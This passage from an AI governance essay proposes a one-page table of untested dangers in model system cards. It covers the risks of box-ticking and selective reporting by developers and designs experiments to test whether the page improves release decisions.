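A developer could list 80 gaps, but few people would read them all. The one-page limit helps keep the table short, as does the rule that each row must contain a finding that would change the decision. Rows without one belong in an appendix. But a developer that chooses its own rows could leave out the most embarrassing gaps. To prevent this, it could start from a list of every danger in its safety framework, every version it plans to sell and every test it ran on the previous model, and publish that full list in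 the appendix. Outsiders could check most of it against public documents.

Publishing some gaps could help attackers. The row on chemical weapons probably reveals little, since anyone can try asking the model about chemistry. A row showing that nobody had tested a filter against requests in a particular language would help an attacker much more. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing a statement from that body. The public row could then read "one weakness in the tests of safeguards", with an owner and a date. Readers would have to trust the outside body, but they would still know that a gap existed.

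Box-ticking is a more serious problem. Reuel and colleagues note that forms and checklists for AI documentation have historically not caught on, partly because they duplicate work. In their own system, no one filled in the voluntary field for whether a model or test is still maintained. A developer could also fill in every column of the gap page yet commit to little, for example by setting the warning line at a score no model could reach.

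An outside evaluator could review the lines before the release. Developers could also keep old pages online with the original due dates. If the row on agents reappeared with a new date when Heron 3 launched, readers would see that the developer had postponed the test. A regulator could make some tests a condition of staying on the market, as with medicines, because otherwise a developer that misses a date faces only some embarrassment.

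### A trial with realistic system cards

Nobody seems to have tested whether a page like this improves release decisions. Dhar and colleagues concede that their format has not been proven useful, and suggest comparing short and detailed versions to see whether readers can recognise unsupported claims. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people from technical and policy roles and received generally positive feedback on their system, but that feedback doesn't show that the system helps people make better decisions.

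A trial could use an invented system card of realistic length. Half the readers would get the gaps scattered through the text, as in most current cards, and half would get the same facts on a single page at the front. The gaps would also differ between two versions of the card. In one, the most closely related evidence would show that the untested dangers were probably small, and in the other, that at least one was probably serious. Each reader would choose whether to release the model, add safeguards or wait. They would also estimate the chance of a severe incident and then list the gaps from memory.

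The second variation is essential, because a page that only made everyone more cautious would look like a success if all the gaps in the trial were serious. Suppose that when the gaps are scattered through the report, 40% of readers hold back the model with serious gaps and 30% hold back the one with minor gaps. A useful page might raise the first figure to 60% and leave the second at 30%. If it raised both by 20 points, readers would be no better at telling the two apart. The experimenters would need about 180 readers in each of the four groups, or 720 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the useful pattern at the usual 5% significance level.

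Few people have approved the release of an advanced model, so most of the 720 readers would have to come from related work, such as biosecurity, computer security and technology policy. A smaller group of experienced reviewers could then judge several cards each. That would give more data per person, but researchers would need to analyze each reviewer's first judgment separately, because reviewers would compare later cards with earlier ones. To test whether readers forget the gaps, half of them could make their decision a week after reading, some with the page in front of them and some without it.

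Another experiment should study the people who write the page. Volunteers could play a developer's staff and earn a bonus if their model is released and causes no simulated incident. One group would have to publish the gaps in the model's safety testing before recommending a release, a second would also have to list an owner and a date for each gap, and a third would publish nothing. If moral licensing is a real danger here, the first group should recommend release more often than the third. The owner and date would be worth keeping if they reversed that effect.
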